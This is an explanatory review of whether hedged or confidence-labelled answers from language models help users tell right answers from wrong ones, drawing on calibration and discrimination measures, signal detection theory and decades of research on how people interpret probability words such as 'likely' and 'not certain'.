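# Can Hedged Answers From Language Models Help Users Spot Errors?

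## What would it mean for a hedge to help?

Answers from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are fluent and read much the same whether they are right or wrong. One proposed remedy is to have the model state how sure it is, which researchers call verbalized uncertainty. The statement can be a number ("80% sure") or a hedge, a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" that marks an answer as less than certain. Hedges lower people's trust in an answer, but that alone doesn't show that they help people pick out the wrong answers. A few ideas from statistics and psychology make this distinction precise.

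### From the model's confidence to the user's decision

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) put a physics question to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. A moving cart hits a cart at rest and sticks to it. What do the two carts have in common right after the collision: velocity, kinetic energy, mass or linear momentum? One version of the model's reply read "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", where A stood for velocity.

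That sentence is based on a number called the model confidence. To get it, Steyvers and colleagues read off the probability the model assigned to each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next thing to write, scaled the four probabilities to add up to one, and took the chosen letter's share.

A hedge's wording may not match the model's internal confidence. In this case, the researchers instructed GPT-3.5 to say that it was not sure, regardless of its confidence, and produced other versions of the same answer with "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure". *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the term "faithful uncertainty" for wording that matches the model's internal confidence, whether or not that confidence is accurate.

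Then a user reads "not sure" and estimates the chance that the answer is right, which is the human confidence. One reader may take the phrase to mean even odds and another "probably wrong". Finally, the user accepts the answer, rejects it, or looks it up.

Velocity is the right answer, so rejecting it because of the hedge would be underreliance. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) divides the work in a similar way for an AI that places puzzle pieces by following a person's instructions. The AI has to identify its uncertainty and communicate it, and the person has to recognize it and act on it. A hedge can fail at any of these steps. Careful wording won't help if the model's confidence is unrelated to its errors. Even when the confidence is good, the user can't see it if every answer gets the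 same cautious preamble.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. If 80% of the answers that a model calls "80% sure" are right, it is well calibrated at that level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size:

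ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the number of answers in all. Zero is perfect.

A model that attaches "80% sure" to every answer and is right 80% of the time has zero calibration error. But the label doesn't help a user find the wrong answers, because the right ones carry it too. Yona and colleagues make this point with a constant 60% and extend it to hedges in words. If a model hedges every answer the same way, its hedges can match its overall error rate and still give no information about any single answer.

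This model lacks discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. The common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model scores 0.5 because its confidence is always 80%.

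Confidence ratings can also be badly calibrated and still separate right answers from wrong ones. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe an imaginary test-taker who gets 60% of the questions right, and who gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. The calibration error is 0.38, which is very poor, but the AUC is 1, so anyone who figures out that this person's 80% answers are wrong can find every error.

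That trick works because the AUC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so halving them all leaves it unchanged. A developer can repair bad calibration afterwards by relabelling the scale, and a listener may be able to relabel it mentally. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether listeners can do this in a study of 200 people. Participants saw a brief animation of coloured dots, then a simulated AI's verdict on which colour was most common, with a confidence score. They judged whether the AI was right, and after each of 50 rounds they learned whether they had judged correctly. The colours were in fact equally common, so the confidence score was the only clue. With an overconfident AI, participants judged 55% of cases correctly in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. Their final accuracy was no better when the scale had no such bias (86%).

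Participants adapted less well when the researchers reversed the scale, so that high confidence meant a probable error. They reached only 69%, and 44% had not really learned the pattern by the later rounds. In principle, a perfectly reversed signal is as informative as a correct one, but people start by assuming that confident means right, and many do not get past that. These participants also got immediate feedback every time, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a tax form usually does not.

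### One hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly. It could hedge every answer, hedge 30 answers picked at random, or hedge 30 answers picked with some skill, so that the hedges fall on 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 15 of the 80 right ones.

| Policy | Hedged: right / wrong | Hedged answers that are wrong | Unhedged: right / wrong | Unhedged answers that are wrong | AUC |
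|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge everything | 80 / 20 | 20% | none | none | 0.50 |
| Hedge 30 at random (on average) | 24 / 6 | 20% | 56 / 14 | 20% | 0.50 |
| Hedge 15 wrong and 15 right | 15 / 15 | 50% | 65 / 5 | 7% | 0.78 |

To get the 0.78, pair each right answer with each wrong one. In 61% of the pairs the right answer is unhedged and the wrong one hedged, which is the order one wants. In 5% the order is backwards. In the remaining 34% both answers have a hedge or neither does, and these ties count half. (The formula that Steyvers and colleagues give for the AUC credits only strict wins. That is harmless with fine-grained percentages, but with only two levels of confidence it would turn 0.78 into 0.61.)

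If the model hedges at random, its hedged answers are as likely to be right as its other answers. With skilled hedging, a hedged answer has a 50% chance of being right, compared with 93% for an unhedged one.

How much this helps depends on what the user can do next. A user with time to check 30 answers will find 15 of the 20 errors by checking the hedged ones, and about 6 by checking 30 at random. A user who cannot check and simply rejects every hedged answer avoids 15 errors but loses 15 right answers. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, this user does no better than someone who accepts all 100 answers. Suppose instead that each accepted error does three units of harm and each rejected right answer does one. Accepting everything then does 60 units of harm. Rejecting the skilfully hedged answers reduces the total to 30, while rejecting randomly hedged ones raises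 it to 66.

### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

The AUC describes the signal. To describe what people do with it, psychologists use signal detection theory, a framework for measuring how well an observer tells a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying it to people who oversee AI systems, and *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) built on that proposal to analyse how people take advice from AI. In this setting, a hit is accepting a right answer and a false alarm is accepting a wrong one. The false alarm rate measures overreliance, and 100% minus the hit rate measures underreliance.

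Two numbers come out of these two rates:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The first number, d' ("d-prime"), measures the person's discrimination and is zero when they accept right and wrong answers equally often. The second, c, measures their criterion, which is how confident they must be in an answer before accepting it. It is negative for someone who tends to accept answers and positive for someone who tends to reject them.

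In the 100-answer example, a user who accepts every unhedged answer and rejects every hedged one has a hit rate of 81% and a false alarm rate of 25% under skilled hedging, so d' is 1.56 and c is close to zero. Under random hedging, both rates are 70% for the same user, so d' is zero.

People start out only a little better than chance at telling when to take an AI's advice over their own judgment. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. When the AI's advice conflicted with a person's own judgment, people adopted it 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those rates correspond to a d' of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly 0.6, the latter reflecting a tendency to stick with their own judgment. Most of the AI systems were specialised classifiers, so the results are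 better evidence about how people judge advice than about chatbots.

The best criterion depends on how common the signal is, how well the observer can detect it, and how good or bad each kind of outcome would be, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains. A nurse checking a dose should require more certainty than someone answering a pub quiz question.

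d' is independent of the criterion only if the evidence for right and for wrong answers follows bell curves of equal width. Fleming and Lau warn that this assumption fails badly when people rate confidence in their own answers, and note that the AUC does not require it. Judging someone else's answers is a different task, but the assumption still needs checking there.

### The limit set by the hedge

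A user who relies only on the hedge cannot separate right answers from wrong ones any better than the hedge does. All hedged answers look alike to this user, and so do all unhedged ones, so the user can only choose what share of each group to accept. In the example, 15 of the 30 hedged answers are wrong, and the user cannot work out which ones from the phrase "I'm not sure". Accepting every unhedged answer and no hedged one puts the hit rate 56 percentage points above the false alarm rate, and every other mixture gives a smaller gap.

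Words can pass on the information in a model's confidence or lose some of it, but they cannot add any. If a model writes "probably" at both 60% and 85% confidence, the user can't tell the two apart. The losses can be large. Steyvers and colleagues found that the internal confidence of three models separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 or a little more, while the AUC was about 0.6 for people who read the models' ordinary explanations. Users may also fail to make full use of confidence scores they can see. In the experiment with the reversed scale, an ideal observer of the scores could have judged 97% of cases correctly, but participants levelled off between 86% and 88% even when the scale was in the right order.

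To do better than the limit, a user needs information from somewhere else, such as checking the answer or prior knowledge. Even mediocre prior knowledge can help a lot. Suppose a user's own sense of the subject separates right from wrong answers with a d' of 1, meaning that the averages for right and wrong answers are one standard deviation apart. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) gives a formula for converting this to an AUC, Φ(d'/√2), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. The result is 0.76, close to the skilled hedges' AUC of 0.78. A user who combined the two ideally would reach about 0.87, but less if the user and the model go wrong on the same questions.

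*Beyond Accuracy* also reports an experiment in which this kind of combination improved accuracy. The 110 participants watched coloured dots, named the most common colour, and then saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence before giving a final answer. Alone, they were right about 55% of the time. In four groups the AI was right 66% of the time, and only the quality of its confidence scores differed. When the scores were uninformative (AUC 0.5), participants' final answers were right 67% of the time, about as often as the AI's own. Their accuracy rose to 69% at an AUC of 0.76, 73% at 0.89, and 78% at 0.99, well above what either the participants or the AI achieved alone. A fifth group also reached 78% with an AI that was right only 55% of the time but had an AUC of 0.99, so they did better than the groups whose AI was more accurate but had less informative confidence scores.

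Their mathematical model has an exception that matters for ordinary chatbot use. If the user knows nothing about the subject and has to give an answer, the best policy is always to take the AI's, so the quality of its confidence makes no difference to the final score. A hedge helps only when the user has a competing answer, a source to consult, or the option of leaving the question open.

### Two hypotheses

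According to one account, hedges improve discrimination, meaning that users become warier of the answers that are more likely to be wrong and still accept the rest. According to a competing account, hedges only move the criterion, meaning that users become warier in general and reject more right answers along with the wrong ones. Poelitz and colleagues interpret a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, on the phrase "I'm not sure, but", as a sign that expressions of uncertainty can shift reliance broadly in this second way.

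The accounts overlap, because a well-placed hedge also works by shifting the user's criterion. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) describes the best response to a system with two possible outputs, which is to use a separate criterion for each. For hedges, this means a strict criterion for hedged answers and a lenient one for the rest. Switching between them raises the user's overall discrimination if hedged answers are more often wrong, but cannot do so if the hedges are random. If a hedge on one answer makes the user strict about every answer, it has only made the user more distrustful in general.

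In an experiment, a general distrust of answers can look like an improvement in users' ability to spot errors. Suppose that without hedging, users accept 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | Good decisions per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hedging | 90% | 70% | 0.8 | 78 |
| Only the criterion moves | 65% | 35% | 0.8 | 65 |
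| Discrimination improves | 90% | 35% | 1.7 | 85 |

In both lower rows, overreliance falls by half. A study that counted only the errors people accepted would report the same improvement in both cases, though in one of them users make worse decisions overall than they did without hedges. The difference between the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers, one of the measures Poelitz and colleagues use, does not fully solve the problem, because it still grows from 20 points to 30 when only the criterion moves and d' stays the same. To tell the two hypotheses apart, researchers need both acceptance rates and a measure, such as d' or the AUC, that a general shift in trust does not change.

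## What numbers do people hear in probability words?

Before a hedge can change a user's decision, the user has to judge from its wording how likely the answer is to be right. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people interpret such wording, mostly using probability phrases such as "likely" or "doubtful", which convey a chance without a number. Participants read the phrases alone or in sentences about everyday events and medical risks, not in answers from an AI. They disagreed widely about what number each phrase meant, but much less about which of two phrases conveyed the higher chance.

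### How to measure what a phrase means

The simplest method is to ask people for one number. In *Variability in the interpretation of probability phrases used in Dutch news articles*, Willems, Albers and Smeets showed people Dutch sentences such as "It is likely that this hotel is fully booked" and had them set a slider between 0% and 100%. Single numbers are quick to give, so surveys of this kind can be large. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes an online quiz with more than 5,000 participants. Over half of their estimates were multiples of 10 and almost a third ended in 5, so small differences between answers mean little.

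A single number also doesn't show how vague the phrase is to the person answering. Someone who answers 70% for "probably" might have accepted 65% or 80% just as readily. Researchers can instead ask for the range of chances the phrase could describe, or give a number and ask which phrases suit it. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989) tried all three methods on 18 phrases in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* and got highly consistent results. In ranking tasks, participants give no numbers and put the phrases in order from least to most likely.

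Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, used a richer description, the membership function. It gives every probability a grade for how well it fits the phrase, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built a simple version from three answers per person: the lowest chance the phrase could mean (L), the best estimate (B) and the highest chance (U). Straight lines join the three points:

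μ(p) = (p − L) / (B − L) for p between L and B

μ(p) = (U − p) / (U − B) for p between B and U

μ(p) = 0 everywhere else

Two hypothetical readers interpret the word "likely" differently. Reader A takes it to mean about 75%, with a possible range of 50% to 95%. Reader B takes it to mean about 85%, with a possible range of 60% to 100%. Their grades are as follows.

| Chance | 55% | 65% | 75% | 85% | 95% |
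|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reader B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.33 |

Reader A's grade of 0.6 at 65% is (65 − 50) / (75 − 50). It means that this reader finds 65% a passable example of "likely", not that there is a 60% chance the speaker meant 65%. The grades need not add up to one.

Several summary numbers follow from the curve. The peak is the chance that fits best, and the support is the range with grades above zero. Wallsten and Budescu (1995), in *A review of human linguistic probability processing*, also describe an average of all the probabilities weighted by their grades, and a measure of spread around it:

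W = ∫ p μ(p) dp / ∫ μ(p) dp

V² = ∫ (p − W)² μ(p) dp / ∫ μ(p) dp

For a triangle, W is the mean of the three corners, so Reader A's W is 73%. This is slightly below the peak because the curve stretches further to the left. Reader A's V is about 9 percentage points.

Three answers give only a rough curve. In *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987) measured the curves in more detail with 20 graduate students, who each came for three sessions of about 45 minutes. A phrase appeared at the top of a screen above two wheels of chance with red and yellow sectors. The student moved an arrow towards the wheel whose chance of landing on yellow fitted the phrase better, and moved it further if the difference in fit was bigger. The students never had to name a number. Each phrase had six wheels, which made 15 pairs to judge. The researchers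 averaged each wheel's advantage over the others and rescaled the results so that the best-fitting wheel got a 1.

The students also rated the wheels one at a time. The two methods nearly always gave curves of the same shape, but in 52 of 100 comparisons the curve from these direct ratings lay above the other, which makes the phrase look vaguer. The opposite happened in only about a dozen. The shape of a membership function is therefore more trustworthy than its exact width.

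The curves capture something about how people use the words. Wallsten and colleagues used curves from one task to successfully predict a separate set of judgments, in which participants said which of two phrases better described a given chance. Wallsten and Budescu report that in a later experiment the curves were also broadly consistent with people's bids for gambles whose odds a forecaster had described in words.

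### Average values

Two reviews have pooled the single-number studies. *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) combined data from 21 articles published from 1967 to 2018 on 35 phrases, each with data from at least four studies. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) covered 33 studies in which laypeople read health information in English, and in 24 of them participants were asked for numbers. In the table, the figures for "impossible", "perhaps" and "definite" come from Vogel and colleagues, with confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors. The rest come from Andreadis and colleagues.

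| Phrase | Studies | Pooled mean | 95% confidence interval | Lowest and highest study average | Lowest and highest individual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 5 | 7% | 0–14% | – | – |
| Rare | 7 | 10% | 8–12% | 7–21% | 0–80% |
| Unlikely | 6 | 18% | 15–21% | 13–27% | 0–85% |
| Possible | 6 | 43% | 37–50% | 37–62% | – |
| Perhaps | 4 | 50% | 43–57% | – | – |
| Probable | 5 | 70% | 67–73% | 66–74% | 20–100% |
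| Likely | 6 | 72% | 70–74% | 66–94% | – |
| Very likely | 3 | 84% | 79–89% | 75–93% | 20–100% |
| Definite | 4 | 95% | 90–99% | – | – |

The confidence interval shows how precisely the studies estimate the average, not how much people agree. For "probable", the interval is only six points wide, but individual answers ranged from 20% to 100%. That range, which comes from only four studies, exaggerates the disagreement because a single unusual participant can widen it.

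Standard deviations give a fairer picture of how much people's answers vary. Ho and colleagues studied two groups of military and intelligence analysts, one Canadian and one British, who use probability phrases at work. For each of eight phrases, they measured how well the analysts thought different probabilities fit it (its "membership function"). For "likely", the best-fitting probability averaged 73% among the Canadians and 74% among the British, with standard deviations of 19 and 10 points. If the Canadians' answers followed a bell curve, about a third would fall below 55% or above 92%.

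Vogel and colleagues conclude that their 35 phrases form a common vocabulary, spread evenly over the scale from 7% to 95%. This is true of the averages, except for a gap between "perhaps" at 50% and "reasonably possible" at 62%, the largest between neighbouring phrases. A speaker who thinks something is only slightly more likely than not therefore has no familiar phrase for it. The averages also varied more from study to study than chance would explain for 29 of the 35 phrases, including "uncertain" and "not certain", the closest on the list to a chatbot's "I'm not sure". Some of that variation comes from mixing medical, financial and neutral settings, because the same phrase can suggest different numbers in each.

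### Differences between people and within one person

The numbers people give for a phrase can vary because each person finds it vague, because people disagree about what it means, or because the same person answers differently on another day. These causes affect readers of hedged answers differently. If everyone finds a phrase equally vague, they still get the same rough message. But if each reader has a precise but different number in mind, one may check the answer while another accepts it.

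Most phrases are vague even to one person. Wallsten and Budescu report that participants in the 1986 experiments gave a median range of about 10 points for "almost certain" and "almost impossible", and over 50 points for "possible".

People also disagree about the shape of the curve, not just where it peaks. In experiments by Rapoport and colleagues, 20 students and two methods produced 40 curves for "possible". Of these, 22 had a single peak, six rose steadily across the chances tested (32% to 77%), three fell steadily, and nine had no easily interpretable shape. Wallsten and Budescu describe a similar split over "unlikely" in a 1990 experiment. In a quarter of the curves, the phrase fitted better the lower the chance was. Two thirds had a peak, so a very small chance fitted worse than a moderately small one. A person with the first kind of curve may take "unlikely" to mean nearly impossible,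 while a person with the second kind may think of something that happens now and then.

People vary as much in the words they choose to describe a probability as in the numbers they take those words to mean. Budescu, Weinberg and Wallsten (1988) asked 20 people to describe 11 different probabilities in their own words, and the participants used 111 distinct phrases.

Little of this disagreement comes from differences between groups. *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability* (Kong, Barnett and Mosteller, 1986) found nearly the same median values among physicians, medical students and other medical professionals. In Kucharski's quiz, Americans' estimates for the same phrase were about 1.03 times as high as those of British participants. Training in probability does not seem to remove the disagreement either, since the statisticians surveyed by Willems and colleagues also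 disagreed with one another. A developer therefore could not solve the problem by writing separate hedges for experts and laypeople.

Interpretations vary less within one person than between people. Willems and colleagues cite two earlier studies. Bryant and Norman (1980), in *Expressions of Probability*, found that people's interpretations were consistent over time, and Budescu and Wallsten (1985), who tested 32 people at a university, found that individuals ranked phrases consistently. Rapoport and colleagues repeated their measurements after a day or two and found an average correlation of 0.86 between each student's grades in the two sessions. This correlation would not reveal a uniform shift in the grades, and two days is a short interval. Still, the students' curves kept their general form and differed substantially from one another.

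In the 1988 experiment with 111 phrases, however, participants described each chance several times, and for about half of the phrases and numbers they used, the variation within one person was larger than the variation between people. People can produce this variation without changing their minds. Someone who calls both a 60% chance and an 80% chance "likely" adds to it while using the word consistently. Wallsten and Budescu note a similar difficulty with studies that ask for a single number twice, because a changed answer could reflect either carelessness or a phrase that was vague all along.

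If each person's meanings are fairly stable, a listener can in principle learn what a particular speaker means by "probably", much as the participants in Li and Steyvers' experiment learned to discount an overconfident AI. The problem for a chatbot is that it uses the same phrase with millions of people who each have their own number for it.

Averaging over people can hide the difference between vagueness and disagreement. Ho and colleagues averaged their participants' curves into one group curve per phrase, which is useful for choosing a wording that suits most people, but Rapoport and colleagues had earlier called such averages meaningless. Suppose one reader uses "possible" only for chances near 10% and another only for chances near 60%. The average of their curves covers both ranges and makes "possible" look vague, although each reader uses it precisely.

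### Where people disagree most

Willems and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that people disagree most about phrases for chances between 20% and 80%, and least about extreme ones such as "certain", "never" and "impossible". Kucharski's quiz data fit this pattern. Answers varied most for "realistic possibility", which the British government officially uses for a chance of 40% to 50%.

People read "possible" in two ways. Willems and colleagues describe a 1990 study by Mosteller and Youtz in which some respondents took the word literally, as any chance from 0% to 100%, while others associated it with things that hardly ever happen, as in "barely possible".

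Some phrases do express the middle of the scale clearly. "Tossup" and "even odds" are among the few with narrow membership functions, and Wallsten and Budescu cite a study of 65 people in which the median range for "tossup" was zero. The difficulty comes from the words people actually use for middling confidence.

Part of the agreement at the extremes also arises because the scale ends at 0% and 100%. Answers that average 95% cannot have a standard deviation above 22 points, whereas answers that average 50% can have one of up to 50 points.

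Phrases for low probabilities can cause more disagreement than this pattern suggests. Among Ho and colleagues' Canadian analysts, the standard deviation was 32 points for "remote chance" and 26 for "very unlikely", compared with 11 for "very likely". The average for "remote chance" was 28%. Since no answer can be below zero, a standard deviation of 32 means that at least one analyst put the phrase at nearly 60% or higher. The British analysts had smaller standard deviations overall, but they were still about twice as large for "unlikely" (22 points) as for "likely" (10). Each group had only about 30 people, so a few odd answers could change these figures considerably, but they are still a reason not to assume that a phrase is clear just because it is meant to sound extreme.

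### How much disagreement speakers expect

Speakers do not seem to know how differently others read their words. Brun and Teigen (1988) asked medical doctors to give, for each of 14 phrases, a range that would contain 90% of other doctors' interpretations. On average, the ranges contained less than 65% of them, even though members of a single profession might be expected to share a vocabulary. Budescu and Wallsten called the result of this overconfidence an "illusion of communication".

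Listeners also tend to hear phrases as less extreme than speakers intend. Wallsten and Budescu cite two experiments, with very different methods, in which people who received a forecast in words generally assigned it a value closer to 50% than the forecaster had meant. In one of them, phrases also seemed vaguer to people when someone else had chosen them. If the same holds for chatbots, users may take a phrase that correctly expresses 90% confidence to mean less than 90%, and a phrase for 10% to mean more than 10%.

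### What people agree on

People agree more on how to rank probability phrases than on what number each one means. Kong and colleagues compared their results for seven phrases with those of an earlier study and found the same order but different numbers. Vogel and colleagues cite a comparison of 23 phrases among British, Greek and Malaysian participants in which the order was fairly stable across the groups but the numbers differed considerably. They also describe a proposal that a phrase's rank in a person's own vocabulary is a good guide to what that person means by it. Under this proposal, two people's third-strongest phrases would have similar meanings even if the wording differed.

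Andreadis and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from their review. Individual answers ranged from 0% to 80% for "rare" and from 10% to 100% for "common", so they see no guarantee that patients will think a "common" side effect is more likely than a "rare" one. But this overlap is between different people's answers. One patient's "rare" can be higher than another's "common" even if both patients put "common" above "rare". To find out whether people reverse the order, researchers have to ask the same person about both words.

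Kucharski's quiz showed participants two phrases at a time and asked which conveys the higher probability. Nobody chose "almost no chance" over "will happen", but participants split almost evenly between "could happen" and "might happen". "Likely" and "probable" are similarly close. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found that phrases built on the two words were numerically synonymous, and Ho and colleagues could not distinguish the analysts' average curves for "likely" and "probably". The order people share therefore has only a limited number of distinct levels. If a model used "could" and "might" for different levels of confidence, its users would split about evenly over which word signals more confidence, whereas "unlikely" and "very likely" are 66 points apart on average.

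## Why does the same chance sound different in different words and settings?

Two probability phrases can lead to different decisions even when people translate them into similar numbers. Most phrases draw attention either to an event happening or to it not happening, a property called directionality. Listeners also interpret a phrase differently depending on how common the event is, how bad it would be, and whether the speaker might be softening bad news.

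### Reasons for and reasons against

Teigen (2025), in *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, recalls an early demonstration of directionality with two imaginary economic forecasters. One said it was possible that the oil price would reach $20 in October. The other said this was "not quite certain". When Teigen asked people which forecaster had the higher probability in mind, two thirds chose the second. He told another group that the price did reach $20 and asked which forecaster had been more right. Two thirds chose the first, whose wording had suggested a lower probability but pointed towards the event happening.

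In 1995, Teigen and Wibecke Brun developed a test of a phrase's directionality. Participants complete a sentence such as "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because..." They give reasons for a rise after "possible", such as growing demand, but reasons against one after "not quite certain", such as the opening of new oil fields. A phrase is positive if most of the reasons favour the event and negative if most go against it.

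A phrase's directionality is separate from how high or low a probability it expresses. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) reports that "a slight possibility" is positive although the chance is low, while "not completely certain" is negative although the chance may be high. People complete statements containing "fifty-fifty" with reasons on both sides. A few low phrases, such as "a small probability", are ambiguous because "probability" suggests reasons for the event and "small" suggests reasons against it. Adding "very" also shows a phrase's direction, since "very likely" means a higher chance than "likely" but "very unlikely" means a lower chance than "unlikely".

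People who disagree about what probability "possible" or "uncertain" means almost all agree on whether the word points toward the event happening or not happening. Listeners can also infer from a speaker's choice of direction how the speaker's estimate has changed. Someone who has raised an estimate from 30% to 60% will typically call the event "probable", whereas someone who has lowered it from 90% to 60% will typically call it "not certain".

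In an experiment that Teigen and Brun published in 1999, directionality changed the advice people gave. Participants read about a patient considering a new and controversial migraine treatment. Nearly all of those told there was "some possibility" that it would help said they would advise her to try it, compared with only a third of those told it was "quite uncertain" whether it would help. Among those given a numerical probability, 58% recommended it.

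Teigen and Brun took both phrases to mean a chance of about 30% to 35%, so they attributed the gap to directionality. Individual interpretations vary so much that "quite uncertain" may simply have sounded lower to many participants. But a difference in perceived probability cannot explain the result of a study of medical treatments cited in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* (Dhami and Mandel, 2022), in which the positive phrase led to more recommendations even though its best-fitting number was lower than that of the negative phrase.

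### "It's probably X" or "I'm not certain it's X"

Suppose a model is 70% confident that velocity is the answer to the question about the colliding carts. It could truthfully write "it's probably velocity" or "I'm not certain it's velocity". The first is close to the model's confidence, since people put "probable" at about 70% on average. The second is much vaguer, as people's numbers for "not certain" ran from 5% to 70% in a study cited in Teigen's review. A user may therefore take the second sentence to mean a lower chance, and its negative direction gives them another reason to reject the answer.

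The migraine results give a rough idea of what could be at stake. Take 100 answers that a model gives with 70% confidence, of which 70 are right. If users accept nearly all of them when they read "probably", they accept about 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. If they accept only a third when they read "not certain", they accept about 23 right answers and 10 wrong ones. The negative wording saves them from 20 errors but costs them 47 right answers. Like a hedge placed at random, it makes their criterion stricter without improving their discrimination. (Judging a factual answer is not the same as recommending a treatment, so the real gap could be smaller or larger.)

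Directionality could help users if it followed the model's confidence. A model could use negative phrases such as "doubtful" only for answers it rates as more likely wrong than right, and positive phrases for the rest, so that the change in direction reinforced the difference in probability. If a model instead alternated between "probably" and "not certain" for variety, users would treat equally reliable answers differently.

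The common hedge "I'm not sure, but it's velocity" combines a negative phrase with a flat assertion. Experiments on single phrases can't show which part influences the reader more.

Direction also matters when people combine opinions. Teigen's review describes experiments in which two financial analysts gave the same verbal forecast. When both said that a stock was "rather likely" to be profitable, people concluded that profit was "quite likely". When both said that a rise was "not completely certain", people thought the chance was lower than either forecast alone suggested. *Combining verbal forecasts* (2022) attributes this difference to the direction of the phrases. A user who asks two chatbots and gets "I'm not certain it's velocity" from both might trust the answer less than after asking only one.

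Strengtheners can also make a statement less believable. Teigen's lecture describes a study in which people found a plain statement, such as "Jack has two cars", more believable than the same statement beginning with "it is certain that". Teigen suggests that mentioning certainty makes a fact sound like a judgment that someone has disputed. It also makes the number less exact, because "it is certain that Jack has two cars" allows for the possibility that he has three.

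### How common or typical the event is

Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox showed in 1986 that people give the same probability phrase a higher number when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one. Listeners seem to combine the phrase with what they already believe about the event's base rate, which is how often it happens in general.

Whether listeners should adjust a speaker's estimate for the base rate depends on what the speaker has already taken into account. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients with a certain symptom, and a test result makes the odds of having it 21 times higher. The odds rise from 1:9 to 21:9, a probability of 70%, so the doctor tells the patient that they "likely" have the disease. If the patient knows the disease is uncommon, treats "likely" as fresh evidence with odds of 7:3, and multiplies those odds by the base rate of 1:9, the result is only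 21%, because this counts the base rate twice. Few people would do this calculation, but even a partial adjustment for the base rate would make the estimate too low.

A user's sense of how plausible a chatbot's answer is could have the same effect. The user may interpret "probably" as a higher chance when the answer is unsurprising. This is useful if the user knows something the model has not considered. But if both rely on the same common belief, "probably" will sound most convincing where that belief is popular, even if it is false.

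People can also interpret the same number differently depending on context. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) cites a finding that base rates affect how people interpret low percentages more than how they interpret high ones. For example, a 20% chance that a stock will rise substantially can sound encouraging to an investor who thinks such rises are very rare.

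The same chance can also sound different depending on where an amount falls in its range. In a study described in Teigen's lecture, participants saw a probability distribution for the cost of a highway, with values from 40 to 170 million dollars. A cost between 100 and 110 million, in the middle of the distribution, had a 16% chance, and 79% of participants called it likely. The highest costs had a combined chance of 16%, as did the lowest, but few participants called either group likely. People apparently used "likely" for a typical value, whereas official scales for expert reports reserve the word for chances of at least 60% or 66%, depending on the scale.

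The word "can" has the opposite tendency. When participants saw how long a sample of computer batteries had lasted and completed the sentence "The battery can last for ... hours", many chose an extreme value that few batteries had reached. If a chatbot writes that a repair "can take six weeks", it may therefore be describing the worst case. If it writes that the repair will "likely take three weeks", the chance of the repair taking exactly three weeks may be below 50%.

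### Severity and tact

A doctor's "possibly" may sound more ominous before "cancer" than before "a cold". Weber and Hilton (1990) studied the effect of severity in medical forecasts. This effect is hard to isolate because severe illnesses also tend to be rare, and rarity lowers people's estimates. Harris and Corner (2011) kept the base rate the same for severe and mild outcomes, and people still gave the same phrase a higher number when the outcome was severe.

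Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) proposed politeness as an explanation. Doctors may say that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and save "probably" for when they are quite certain. If patients expect this tact, they will take "possibly" to mean a higher chance when the news is bad. Teigen notes that patients often recognise such understatements, though people who take them literally are misled.

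Speakers soften their wording. Dhami and Mandel describe an experiment in which people had to tell a friend that the friend's stocks had a 50% chance of losing value. Those who wanted to spare the friend's feelings were more likely to call this "a small probability", while those who only wanted to inform the friend were more likely to say "evenly probable".

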